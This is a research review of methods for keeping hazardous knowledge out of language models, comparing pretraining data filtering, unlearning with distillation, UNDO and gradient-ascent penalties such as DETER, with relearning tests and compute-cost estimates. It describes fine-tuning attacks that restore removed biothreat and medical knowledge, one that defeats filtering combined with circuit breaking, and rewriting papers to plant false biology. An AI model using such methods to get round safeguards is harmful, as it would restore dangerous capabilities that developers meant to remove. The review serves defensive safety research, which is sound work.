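O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter used only a list of suspicious terms and removed about 8% of documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase of training.

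The ordinary model scored 43% on WMDP biology questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, while the filtered models scored 34% to 35% (chance is 25%). When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones scored at chance. They showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training defences had withstood.

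The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and they answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text, largely prevented this. An active method can therefore protect against something that filtering can't. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstract, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

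They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing particular facts. In their tests on smaller models that another team had trained without toxic and harmful text, filtering barely improved resistance to fine-tuning and made the models more vulnerable to prompts containing harmful examples. The case for active penalties may be stronger for such tendencies, given how well Korbak and colleagues' penalised model resisted prompts meant to provoke toxicity.

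O'Brien and colleagues tried to do more than keep models ignorant by teaching them false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on biological threats to include incorrect information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the final phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions but did not improve on filtering overall, and it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

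This is only weak evidence against a penalty, because a model has to learn the vocabulary and style of real papers to predict a convincing false one. Gradient ascent and MaxEnt don't reward fluency in the subject.

### Training a fresh model to copy an unlearned one

Lee and colleagues also ran their oracle matching experiment on arithmetic, trying to keep addition and subtraction while removing multiplication and division. As with Korean, matching the oracle hid the unwanted abilities without removing them.

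They then replaced the oracle, which a developer normally wouldn't have, with a model unlearned by ordinary methods. This procedure, Unlearn-and-Distill, applies GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to a finished model, then trains a randomly initialised student to match the unlearned model's predictions. With all three methods, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, where its teacher was already poor. That teacher scored 62% on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones, while the MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3%.

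The student of a MaxEnt teacher is the closest these experiments come to a model pretrained with MaxEnt. It starts from random weights and learns to give nearly uniform predictions on Korean text. If that made Korean much harder to learn later, the student should have learned it more slowly than the filtered model, but it didn't clearly do so. However, the filtered model's data was labelled perfectly, so there was no missed Korean text for the training towards uniform predictions to counteract. The student may also have picked up a little of the Korean ability that remained in the teacher.

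Retraining a whole model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs the model by distillation from the undamaged copy. The damaged weights are

(1 - α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α controls how much of the old model survives. With α and β both equal to 1, this is a fresh start. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute.

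The results were less impressive on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Resistance to relearning improved, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar tradeoff. They think they undertrained the student, since they trained it on only 0.015% as much text as was in the original pretraining corpus.

### Is this just filtering by another route?

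Roger suggested using GradDiff or MaxEnt during pretraining as part of an argument in the Alignment Forum thread over whether Unlearn-and-Distill amounts to filtering. He suspected that it does, because a teacher that outputs noise on harmful text gives its student little to learn from. One of the paper's authors replied that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering. Roger answered that a developer could use the same small labelled set to train a classifier, then use the classifier to label the rest of the corpus. This seems right, and Rathi and Radford later did something similar.

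The better argument for unlearning was that a developer can inspect and correct an unlearned teacher before paying to train the student, whereas the effects of filtering only become visible after pretraining. Dangerous abilities might also come from combinations of documents that each look harmless, which a classifier could easily miss. Roger doubted that a developer would learn much from inspecting the teacher. Because unlearning is shallow, a teacher that won't help to build a weapon might still predict the relevant pretraining text well. The developer would have to check its predictions on that text, which is about as much work as checking a classifier.

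Addie Foote, another co-author, gave an example of how a teacher can leak information. Suppose the fact to forget is that a company has a data centre in city Y, and the corpus also contains a harmless sentence about its data centre in city Z. If the teacher has learned both facts, it will give some probability to Y when predicting the city in the harmless sentence. A student trained to match those probabilities learns about Y even if a filter has removed every document that mentions it. Applying unlearning to the teacher first could prevent this.

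Foote accepted that unlearning followed by distillation is conceptually similar to filtering followed by ordinary pretraining. Foote and Roger still disagreed about small differences in an unlearned model's predictions on harmless text. Foote thought these differences were important, while Roger thought RMU would hardly change the predictions. Roger was only about 60% confident, and neither side had tested it.

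The data centre example doesn't carry over to ordinary pretraining, where the target is the next token in the text and the model learns nothing about Y from a sentence about Z. Roger's comparison with filtering is therefore stronger there than in distillation, and the case for a penalty depends on whether training against the harmful text does something that ignoring it doesn't.

### Gradient ascent on top of a filter

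*DETER* comes closest to answering this. It trained models from scratch with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as the unwanted domain. It removed the 20% of the corpus that a classifier rated most medical, and used the top 5% for gradient ascent. The 20% contained 99% of medical documents, though more than half of it wasn't medical. The top 5% was 94% medical. Using two thresholds keeps most labelling errors in the data that gets zero loss.

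After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one ascent step at five times the usual learning rate (three times for the largest model). The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model then needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. The researchers applied RMU to the filtered model after training.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with ascent |
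|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest model needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning with ascent as with document filtering, and about 9 times as much as with token removal. Its loss on general text was 0.03 nats higher than with filtering alone. On biology questions, the penalised model did slightly worse than the filtered one but better than the one trained with token removal.

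Most of the effect came from applying the penalty during pretraining. At 521 million parameters, gradient ascent on the finished model raised the amount of fine-tuning needed by only 6%, while using it on the same documents during pretraining raised that amount more than 13-fold. The penalised model's high initial loss doesn't explain the larger increase, because some models with similar resistance started from very different losses.

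Those models differed in how the optimiser kept its running averages. In the main experiments, *DETER* keeps separate averages for ordinary training and ascent. When the smallest model was trained with shared averages, its PubMed loss before fine-tuning was 11 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.5 with separate ones. Yet the two versions took about the same amount of fine-tuning to undo. Sharing also raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.6 nats, compared with 0.6 with separate averages, while the loss on general text barely changed. Much of the interference in a naive implementation could therefore come from the optimiser, and testing on general text might not reveal it.

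### Ascent did better than MaxEnt

Gradient ascent also gave the best tradeoff of the seven forgetting objectives that *DETER* compared in its smallest model. This is surprising, since its objective has no lower bound and it tends to ruin models that are already trained. It did worse when it stopped once a token's probability fell below that of a uniform guess. *DETER* suggests that the ordinary training steps between ascent steps preserve useful predictions, so the penalty doesn't need to specify what the model should predict instead.

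The evidence against MaxEnt is weak, because the researchers tried it at only one strength and ran the relearning test with one random seed. But a closely related objective also did badly. Training the model to match its own random starting point, which predicts almost uniformly, raised the fine-tuning needed for relearning by only 4%, whereas ascent nearly doubled it with a similar increase in general loss.

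The risk of collapse seems overstated for gradient ascent with separate optimiser averages, at least up to a billion parameters. A bounded loss is still easier to control, but there is no evidence in these results that it suppresses more.

At 521 million parameters, beginning ascent 60% of the way through training raised the fine-tuning needed from 13.5 to 16 times that of filtering, but did more damage to biology. Smaller models gained more from a late start. *DETER* suggests that early in training a model hasn't yet separated medical features from general ones, and that larger models do so sooner. The benefit of starting ascent late doesn't conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that masking should start early, because the document filter in *DETER* ran from the beginning of training whenever ascent began.

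### Does slower relearning mean less knowledge?

The models in *DETER* needed very little fine-tuning in absolute terms. Each step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one in two or three steps, while the penalised model needed about 51. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more, although good training data may be harder to obtain.

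The filtered models didn't learn medicine in three steps, and it seems unlikely that any model could. *DETER* also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. The figures below show how far this loss was above the unfiltered model's, in nats per token, for the models with 521 million parameters.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | When PubMed loss matches |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
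| Token removal | 2.64 | 2.34 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Filtering with ascent | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text while getting slightly worse at medical questions. It had presumably learned the style of journal articles, which the unfiltered model, trained on web pages, hadn't fully learned either. The PubMed test therefore measures both style and knowledge, so a 20-fold increase in fine-tuning doesn't mean that medical knowledge is 20 times harder to restore.

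On the medical questions, ascent still works better than document filtering. Even after about 13 times as much fine-tuning, the penalised model remained 0.8 nats worse than the filtered one. Ascent's advantage over token removal is less clear. It delayed the recovery of PubMed loss much longer, but after longer attacks, with 8 million tokens at this size and 16 million at the largest, the penalised model and the one trained with token removal were about equally bad at medical questions.

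The penalty might also have made the models harder to fine-tune on any subject. Every attack in *DETER* used PubMed, so the results don't show whether the models resist learning medicine in particular or fine-tuning in general. A useful control would be to apply ascent of the same strength to an unrelated subject, such as law, and then fine-tune on medicine. If that model resisted too, the penalty would be working by making the weights harder to adapt, which would also make the model harder to customise for harmless purposes.

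### The comparison that remains

Masking every token in a document produces no gradient, so it is the same as removing the document. *DETER* has therefore already compared a penalty with zero loss for whole documents, in models trained from random initialisation, and the penalty led to greater resistance to relearning.

Roger's rule also covers forbidden tokens inside documents that the model otherwise learns from, and that case remains untested. *DETER* tried ascent on only the medical tokens, but the model learned nothing else from those documents. It also tried ascent without a filter in its smallest model. This increased resistance but worsened general loss more than ascent with a filter did, because the model was training normally on the same medical documents in between. Under Roger's rule, the model would never train on the forbidden tokens with the ordinary loss.

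A direct test would repeat the masked, filtered and penalised control runs described earlier, using the same token labels for all three and a penalty weak enough that the models end with similar loss on retained text. The relearning test would measure each model's loss on medical text and its answers to medical questions. It should continue well past the point where the losses match, because the ranking in *DETER* changed with the length of the attack.

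Repeating the test with some labels hidden would show whether the penalty counters leakage. If it does, its advantage over masking should grow as the model trains on more medical text with the ordinary loss, at least until there is so much of this text that the two losses simply compete. *DETER* didn't vary the quality of its labels, and its filter missed only about 1% of medical documents. SGTM is the natural comparison because it already tolerates missing labels without penalising anything.

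## What would it cost in a full training run?

Calculating a forgetting loss adds almost nothing to the cost of training. The added cost is much higher if the method needs a second gradient or if runs have to be repeated. The developer also loses much more if the model ends up less capable in general.

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, of which 2% (20 billion) have forget labels. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. The whole run therefore takes about 6 × 8 billion × 1 trillion operations, or 4.8 × 10²².

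*EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a real run of about this size, which took 5.7 × 10²² operations and 250,000 GPU-hours at an estimated cost of €500,000. At the same speed, the example would take 210,000 GPU-hours and cost €420,000. The example would take only about 36,000 H100 GPU-hours at the speed of the largest run in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a comparison of optimisers. Because speeds vary so much, the table gives each cost as a share of the run.

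| Cost | Assumption | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | A classifier with 100 million parameters reads the whole corpus | 0.4% |
| Processing forget text | The model reads 20 billion tokens that document filtering would remove | 2% |
| Calculating the penalty | Ten extra operations for each of 50,000 vocabulary entries | Under 0.001% |
| Second gradient, forget text in separate documents | The GPUs exchange one more gradient at every step | 4% |
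| Second gradient, forget tokens scattered | Every sequence needs another backward pass | 67% |
| Pilot runs | 15 runs with 1.4 billion parameters | 7% |
| One setback | The developer returns to a checkpoint and repeats 5% of training | 5% |
| Lost general ability | Loss on general text rises from 2.50 to 2.51 nats | 8% |

Without the scattered-token row, the total is about 26%. UNDO, which removes an ability after training, needed 60% to 80% of the compute of full retraining.

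### Labels and extra text

Filtering also needs labels, so a penalty adds to the labelling work only to the extent that it needs more accurate labels. A classifier with a billion parameters would add 4% to training compute if it read all the text, but only 0.2% if it read the 5% flagged by a classifier that uses less compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a similar two-stage design and kept the total compute for filtering under 1% of training compute.

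The 2% overhead for processing forget text is relative to removing whole documents. With loss masking, the model already processes the forget tokens, so replacing the masked loss with a penalty adds almost no compute. *DETER*'s schedule of one ascent step after every 50 ordinary steps also adds about 2% to compute.

An inefficient implementation could slow training by more than this. One stage of *EngGPT2*'s training reached only about 8% of its GPUs' peak speed, which its report attributes partly to masking and data-dependent processing. If a forgetting objective reduced utilisation from 40% to 36%, the run would take 11% longer even with no extra arithmetic.

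### A second gradient

With a weighted sum of losses, one backward pass gives the gradient of the sum. Projection methods need the retain and forget gradients separately, and the compute this takes depends on how the forget text is arranged.

If the forget text is in its own documents, the model can process the two kinds of text in separate passes. The number of operations stays the same, but the GPUs have to exchange two gradients. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) estimates the time for one exchange as

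2(K - 1)/K × M/B

where K is the number of machines, M is the size of the gradient and B is the bandwidth of each link. At two bytes per parameter, the example's gradient takes up 16 GB. With 32 machines and 400 GB per second, an exchange takes 0.08 seconds. A step on 4 million tokens would take about 2 seconds on 256 GPUs at the speed of the H100 run above, so the second exchange adds about 4%. On a network with an eighth of the bandwidth, it would add about 30%, unless the GPUs could keep calculating during the exchange.

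If forget tokens are scattered through otherwise useful documents, separate passes are impossible. The model needs one forward pass and two backward passes over the same sequence, which takes 10 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, an increase of 67%. If 2% of tokens are forget tokens and they are scattered evenly, almost every sequence of 2,048 tokens contains at least one. Concentrating the same tokens in 5% of the sequences would reduce the extra arithmetic to about 3%. Precise token labels therefore greatly increase the compute needed for projection, although they make a simple weighted sum safer.

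*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Hoang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the overhead when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight languages. Ordinary training took 0.6 hours, CAGrad took 0.7, and MGDA and PCGrad took 0.8. Each GPU computed the gradient for one language and received the other seven. A forgetting objective has only two gradients to compare, which could lower the overhead. But the test used only eight GPUs, and large clusters often have slower links between machines, which could raise it.

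Hoang and colleagues also reduced the method's memory use. Distributed training already handles gradients in pieces called buckets, so they resolved conflicts within each bucket as it arrived and then released the memory. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, peak memory per GPU was 60.5 GB for ordinary training, 61.3 GB for the method with buckets, and 85.9 GB for the method applied to the whole gradient at once. Accuracy was about the same with or without buckets. One-sided projection would also keep its guarantee with buckets, because if the inner product with the retain gradient is non-negative in every bucket, it is non-negative for the whole network. They tested only fine-tuning, so it is unknown how the method behaves when training starts from random initialisation.

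Some published figures greatly overstate or understate the memory and time that projection would need here. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) estimates that, with 136 tasks and a 3-billion-parameter model, PCGrad would need 816 GB for gradients and over 17 days per pass through its data. Two gradients for the same model would need only 12 GB. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), applying PCGrad took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour reinforcement learning run. Such runs spend much of their time generating text, so the share would be larger in pretraining.

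An option that uses fewer resources is to give forgetting its own steps, as *DETER* does, and project each forget gradient against a stored gradient from ordinary training. *GAC* (2026) does something similar in reinforcement learning, comparing each gradient with the previous one. It stores one extra gradient, divided among the GPUs, and exchanges only a few summary numbers. In the example, the stored gradient would take about 63 MB on each of 256 GPUs.

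### Tuning and failed runs

The pilot runs in the table test five penalty weights at three learning rates, with 20 training tokens per parameter. Using 424-million-parameter models instead would cut the cost from 7% to under 1%, but the results might not carry over to the full model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

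Extrapolating from smaller models can work, as it has for learning rates. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fitted a curve to the best learning rates for models with up to 510 million parameters (excluding embeddings) and used it to choose rates for models with up to about 2.5 billion. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for the weight on a forgetting objective. *DETER* used a lower ascent rate for its largest model than for the others, which suggests that the best strength for a forgetting objective changes with model size. Short pilot runs can also miss damage that appears later, as in the protein experiment.

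A late failure could waste more compute than all the pilots used. If the developer found the damage halfway through and had to start again, they would lose half a run's compute. Regular checkpoints limit this loss only if the developer's tests catch the damage early.

### Turning a rise in loss into lost compute

A small rise in loss can be expensive because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Researchers often describe this relationship with a power law,

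L = a + eC^(-f)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, a is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and e and f are fitted constants. If a forgetting objective raises the loss from L₀ to L₁, the compute needed to undo the rise is larger than the original by a factor of

((L₁ - a)/(L₀ - a))^(1/f)

Most published fits without a floor give an exponent f of about 0.05. At a loss of 2.5 nats, each 0.01-nat rise is then equivalent to losing about 8% of the run's compute. If the developer had used the 2% of compute that processes forget text for ordinary training instead, the loss would have fallen by only about 0.002 nats.

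In Wang and colleagues' SLUNG experiment, the unlikelihood penalty raised the loss on non-toxic Reddit text by 0.041 nats compared with the run that added only non-toxic Reddit text. It raised the loss on general text by about 0.001 nats, which is within the noise. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, undoing the Reddit increase would take a third more compute. The table repeats this calculation with other fits. The first, second and fourth come from *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, and the third from the Chinchilla study of 2022.

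| Fit | Floor (nats) | Exponent | Extra compute to undo 0.041 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0 | 0.048 | 35% |
| Fitted floor | 1.05 | 0.074 | 36% |
| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.154 | 25% |
| Two-part curve, large-scale part | 0.11 | 0.030 | 64% |

The exponents vary fivefold, but the first three answers are fairly close because fits with a higher floor also have a larger exponent. Pairing an exponent with the wrong floor causes a larger error. For example, using Chinchilla's exponent without its floor would give only 10%.

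The two-part curve fits the data best. One term falls quickly as compute grows and the other falls slowly. In a large run mostly the slow term is left, so offsetting a given rise in loss takes more compute. The largest run used to fit the curve had about 1/36 of the example's compute, so the 64% figure is an extrapolation.

The same conversion makes the general-text result less reassuring. The perplexities have an uncertainty of 0.03, equivalent to about 2.4% of compute, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of general ability equivalent to more compute than the labelling and the extra text use combined.

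*DETER*'s largest model had a general loss 0.03 nats higher than it did with filtering alone. If the filtered model's loss was about 3 nats, the penalised model did only as well as a filtered model trained with 19% less compute. That 19% would be the largest item in the example's budget apart from a second backward pass through every sequence. For comparison, SGTM's penalty on general knowledge was at most 6%.

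### Where the conversion misleads

More compute is often a poor way to repair damage in one domain. In the SLUNG experiment, adding 97 million tokens of non-toxic Reddit text lowered the loss on such text by 0.088 nats, about twice the 0.041 nats that the penalty added. A developer could probably recover much of that increase by adding more harmless Reddit text, using far less than a third of the compute of a full run. This would be harder in a domain such as virology, where harmless text is scarcer and looks more like the forbidden text.

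The SLUNG penalty was also active only at the very end of training, so its effect can't be scaled up directly to a full run.

The recent fits come from models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while the example uses 125. Further training improves a heavily trained model less, so undoing the damage that way would take more compute than the formula suggests.

A better method is to measure the curve directly. Rathi and Radford trained ordinary models with different amounts of compute, measured their losses on the same text as the filtered models, and interpolated between the results. On medical text, the filtered models improved more slowly with compute than the ordinary ones. The compute equivalent of an intervention can therefore change with scale, so a penalty equivalent to losing 5% of training compute in a small model might be larger or smaller in a large one.

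### Reducing the dose

Spreading out the penalty may reduce the damage. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on question-answering tasks. They wanted the model to learn one task better by forgetting others. For every seven examples of that task, they applied gradient ascent to one of the model's own answers to another task, with a weight of 0.05 or 0.1.

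They compared this periodic schedule with doing all the unlearning first and with unlearning at random points, keeping the ratio of learning to unlearning the same. The table covers 25 combinations of tasks to learn and forget, and compares accuracy on the learned task with that of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Timing of unlearning | Combinations where accuracy fell | Largest relative fall |
|---|---|---|
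| Periodic | 2 | 4.5% |
| All before learning | 14 | 73.9% |
| Random | 17 | 13.1% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the worst drops in accuracy to early unlearning that damaged basic knowledge from pretraining. This supports mixing gradient ascent with ordinary training instead of concentrating it in one block. The advantage over random timing is less certain, because under random timing accuracy fell on the same three tasks and rose on a fourth, whatever the model was forgetting. This suggests that something other than the forgetting, such as the order of the learning examples, caused part of the difference.

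The periodic schedule also caused some superficial forgetting. When the model learned free-form mathematics and unlearned multiple-choice tasks, it often stopped choosing one of the listed options, even on tasks it was not meant to forget. Even a low dose of unlearning can therefore damage a general skill.

They chose which answers to unlearn by estimating how strongly each one conflicted with the task they wanted the model to learn. This took about as much compute as one extra pass through the candidate answers. A similar pass over the example's 20 billion forget tokens would add 2% to the run's compute. But the estimate also requires a model already trained on that task, which a developer doesn't have at the start of pretraining.

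Penalising only selected tokens reduces the amount of forgetting training but doesn't save much compute, because the model still has to process the rest of each document. The main benefit is less damage to general ability, which usually matters more than the compute saved.

### Starting late

Starting the penalty 60% of the way through training would cut the run's compute by at most 1.2%, but it would greatly reduce the compute needed for tuning. A developer could train one model up to that point, save it, and test several penalty weights from the same checkpoint. Testing five weights on the last tenth of training would take the compute of half a full-size run, compared with five runs if each started from scratch.

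The effect of a late start on forgetting is harder to predict. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked best from the beginning. Sam and colleagues started safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining and found no single best time. Starting at 20% to 60% often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. Starting at the beginning made it easier to steer the model towards safe output with safety-aware decoding. These interventions changed the training data, so a penalty might behave differently.

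Their late-starting models also saw only safe text in the first phase, which may matter because material learned early can be hard to remove. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed text about music into the pretraining of some models. They then trained all the models on music until the models stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. In the main experiment, the 135-million-parameter models were about equally good at music before the chemistry training, but those that had seen music during pretraining forgot less of it afterwards. Early exposure also helped when every model saw the same total amount of music text.

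A full pass through the music text made up between 0.3% and 3% of the pretraining tokens. *Mix Early, Forget Less*, which describes very similar experiments, also finds that a few percent of the pretraining mixture is enough. The example's 2% of forget text falls in this range. If the model trained normally on that text until the penalty began, it might learn the forbidden subject in a form that later training could not easily remove.

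But deliberate unlearning may follow a different pattern. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) cites work in which material introduced late in training was the hardest to unlearn. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), models trained on the same four datasets in different orders responded differently to the same unlearning procedure. These findings could be consistent with Feng and colleagues' result, because they measured how well knowledge survived training on an unrelated subject, whereas gradient ascent targets the knowledge directly.

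A developer can avoid depending on either result by filtering or masking the forget text until the penalty begins, as *DETER* did with its document filter.
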